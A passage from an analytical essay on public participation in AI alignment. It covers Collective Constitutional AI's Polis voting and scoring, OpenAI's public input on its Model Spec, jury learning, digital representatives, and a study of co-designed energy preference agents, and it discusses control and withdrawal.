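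Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool for voting on one another's statements. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and people could add their own after voting on 30. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then reduced the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that they thought the training could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

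Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was

(share of group A who agree) × (share of group B who agree).

A statement with 90 per cent support in the larger group and 40 per cent in the smaller one scores 0.36. One with 70 per cent support in both groups scores 0.49, although slightly fewer people agree with it overall. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement needed at least 72 per cent support in each group.

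*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the project points towards more democratic alignment, but cautions that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly addresses this concern, because the smaller group could block a statement, though it could not get one adopted without the larger group's support. The formula also protects only people who vote alike on many statements. If blind people made up 3 per cent of each group and all rejected a statement that everyone else supported, the statement would still score 0.94.

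Huang and colleagues merged similar statements by hand, then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias than the other on a test covering nine social dimensions, and did about as well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked about contentious topics, it tended to reframe the matter positively instead of refusing to answer.

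It is hard to tell how much of this came from the public. The researchers removed repetition from the public's constitution, while Anthropic's used the word "harmless" six times, so the two differed in emphasis as well as in who wrote them. Lower bias also doesn't show that participants got what they voted for. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether such a model follows any particular principle. Anthropic later added a disability rights principle from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

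In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible responses to sensitive requests, instead of asking them about principles, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. The participants largely agreed with the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI considered changing it and adopted only some of the changes. People may find it easier to judge a response than to foresee the effects of a general rule. But someone still has to turn their rankings into rules, and OpenAI did that itself.

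### Predicted jurors and digital representatives

In jury learning, a practitioner chooses a jury and a model predicts its votes, which shows how much the choice of jurors matters. When practitioners tried it in a study by Gordon and colleagues, the juries they chose changed 14 per cent of the classifications. But the annotators whom the model imitates never discuss the case, and may not know that its predictions are used in place of their votes.

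*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning language models to give each member of a group their own agent, which speaks for them as the group tries to find a consensus. The paper defines a good representative as one that can replace the person and leave the group with an equivalent outcome.

This definition suits a researcher who wants to simulate the group, but it is too weak for an agent that speaks for someone. Suppose seven of nine people vote for a plan. An agent for one of the two dissenters could vote either way without changing the result, so it would meet the definition even if it misrepresented that person. But the dissenter may still have wanted the objection on record, or hoped to persuade the others next time.

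### Agents that people help to build

Another approach is to let people correct their own stand-ins. For *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in Britain build agents to represent their preferences about household energy. Few people have settled views on the subject, and many would gladly leave it to software. One participant said, "I cannot get my head around energy tariffs".

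Fell chose the participants from 112 people who had answered a screening survey, to get a range of ages, home technology and experience with AI. The participants answered questions about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description of each person. They then corrected their descriptions in interviews scheduled for an hour. Most changes were additions, such as a health condition that made it unsafe to turn the heating down. People also toned down flattering claims. One participant, described as environmentally responsible, said, "whether I really am is another matter".

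Participants then gave their views on three energy scenarios and commented on their agents' answers. When a participant and their agent clearly disagreed, Fell used the participant's comments to update the description and reran the scenario. Some corrections had to be very specific. Agents kept supporting a "social tariff", a cheaper rate for households that struggle with bills, until Fell added to the description that the person preferred other kinds of help. A correction like that may fix one answer without helping the agent predict the participant's other answers.

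Later, the participants and their agents separately answered questions about five new scenarios. Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. But while some agents took the same side as their participant on every new question, others did so on almost none. Participants sometimes took neither side, but the agents always took one and more often expressed "strong" views. On questions with numerical answers, participants' answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale.

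One question asked about slowing the charging of electric cars when there is little renewable power. Whenever an agent disagreed with the person it represented, the agent was in favour and the person was against. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents wrote about the benefits to the electricity grid. The interviews had not covered car charging, so the agents had no specific information to use. In general, the agents did best on questions where participants agreed, which are also where a personal description matters least.

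When participants rated their agents, they had seen only the interview answers, not the answers to the new questions. Most of the interview answers were good from the start or had improved after the participants' corrections. Fell suggests other reasons for their confidence. People tend to accept general descriptions as personal (the Barnum effect) and to value things they helped make. They may also like an agent that makes them sound more considerate. One participant wanted the social tariff to vary by time of day, partly so that people wouldn't "just sit and watch your TV all day". The agent instead stressed how hard it would be for struggling households to change when they use power. The participant said it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

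Fell calls this combination an "overtrust engine" and points out that a person and an agent can come to agree because either or both of them changed. A person's change of mind is not always a bad sign. One participant who opposed automated control of appliances realised after reading the agent's answer that their real objection was to control by outsiders. A conversation with a friend might have had the same effect. But if a company records only that the two now agree, nobody can tell whether the person corrected the agent or was persuaded by it.

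The study doesn't establish that taking part caused the trust, because it had no comparison group whose agents were built without their help. Twelve people are also too few to show how common the problem is, and some mismatches probably came from people changing their minds. One participant opposed social tariffs in the interview but was neutral by the time of the survey, where the agent, based on the interview, opposed one. But such inconsistency doesn't easily explain why the agents all erred in the same direction about car charging.

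No participant could have noticed that shared error, because each saw only one agent, and a single answer in favour of slower charging looks reasonable. Only someone who compares many agents with many people can see that the agents favour it too often, so someone still needs to check the agents as a group even if people can correct their own. Fell suggests telling users where an agent is untested, restricting it to decisions on which it has done well, or presenting it as an adviser instead of a copy of the user. A designer could also leave some scenarios out of the corrections and show people the agent's first answers to them before asking whether they trust it.

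### Who has the last word

| Design | Who sets the question | Who can correct the stand-in | Who can withdraw | Does the result bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | The researchers, though participants can add statements | The researchers, by changing the principles and retraining | Difficult once votes are pooled and the model is trained | No; Anthropic chose what to adopt |
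| OpenAI's public input | OpenAI | OpenAI | Difficult once rankings have shaped the Spec | No; OpenAI chose what to adopt |
| Jury learning | The practitioner | The practitioner, who also picks the jury | The method gives the original annotators no further role | No |
| Digital representatives | Whoever runs the group decision | Whoever trains the agents | Depends on the organiser; difficult after fine-tuning | Only if the organiser agrees |
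| Co-designed energy agents | Fell | The participant, with Fell operating the model | The participant, who can have the description deleted at any time | No; the agents were for research |

The energy agents give individuals the most control over how a model describes them, but no say in any collective decision. In Collective Constitutional AI, people have some influence over a shared model but can't correct it. People have authority, in Coyne's sense, only if the developer also agrees to follow their decision. Coyne argues that a company can do this even if it designs the process, just as governments set up independent agencies and let them decide. Anthropic could have promised in advance to adopt every principle above a certain score, and it could have let participants approve the final wording. Even then, participants would have been choosing rules for a product that Anthropic had already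 decided to build.

Whitney and Norman propose giving communities control earlier, by letting them create the synthetic data that represents them. An organisation of blind people, for example, could decide which facts a simulated blind respondent needs and refuse uses it considers harmful. Its leaders might not speak for every blind person, but members could at least challenge them, which they can't do with a generator's defaults.

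The right to withdraw also depends on how a developer makes the stand-in. Fell's participants could ask for changes to their descriptions or have them deleted at any time, though they had only a month to withdraw from the study itself. Deletion is straightforward because each stand-in is a written description added to a prompt. If a company instead fine-tunes a model on someone's answers, deleting the answers doesn't remove their effect on the model. The surest way to remove it is to retrain the model without that person's answers, which few companies will do for one request. People need to know which method a company uses before they agree to take part.
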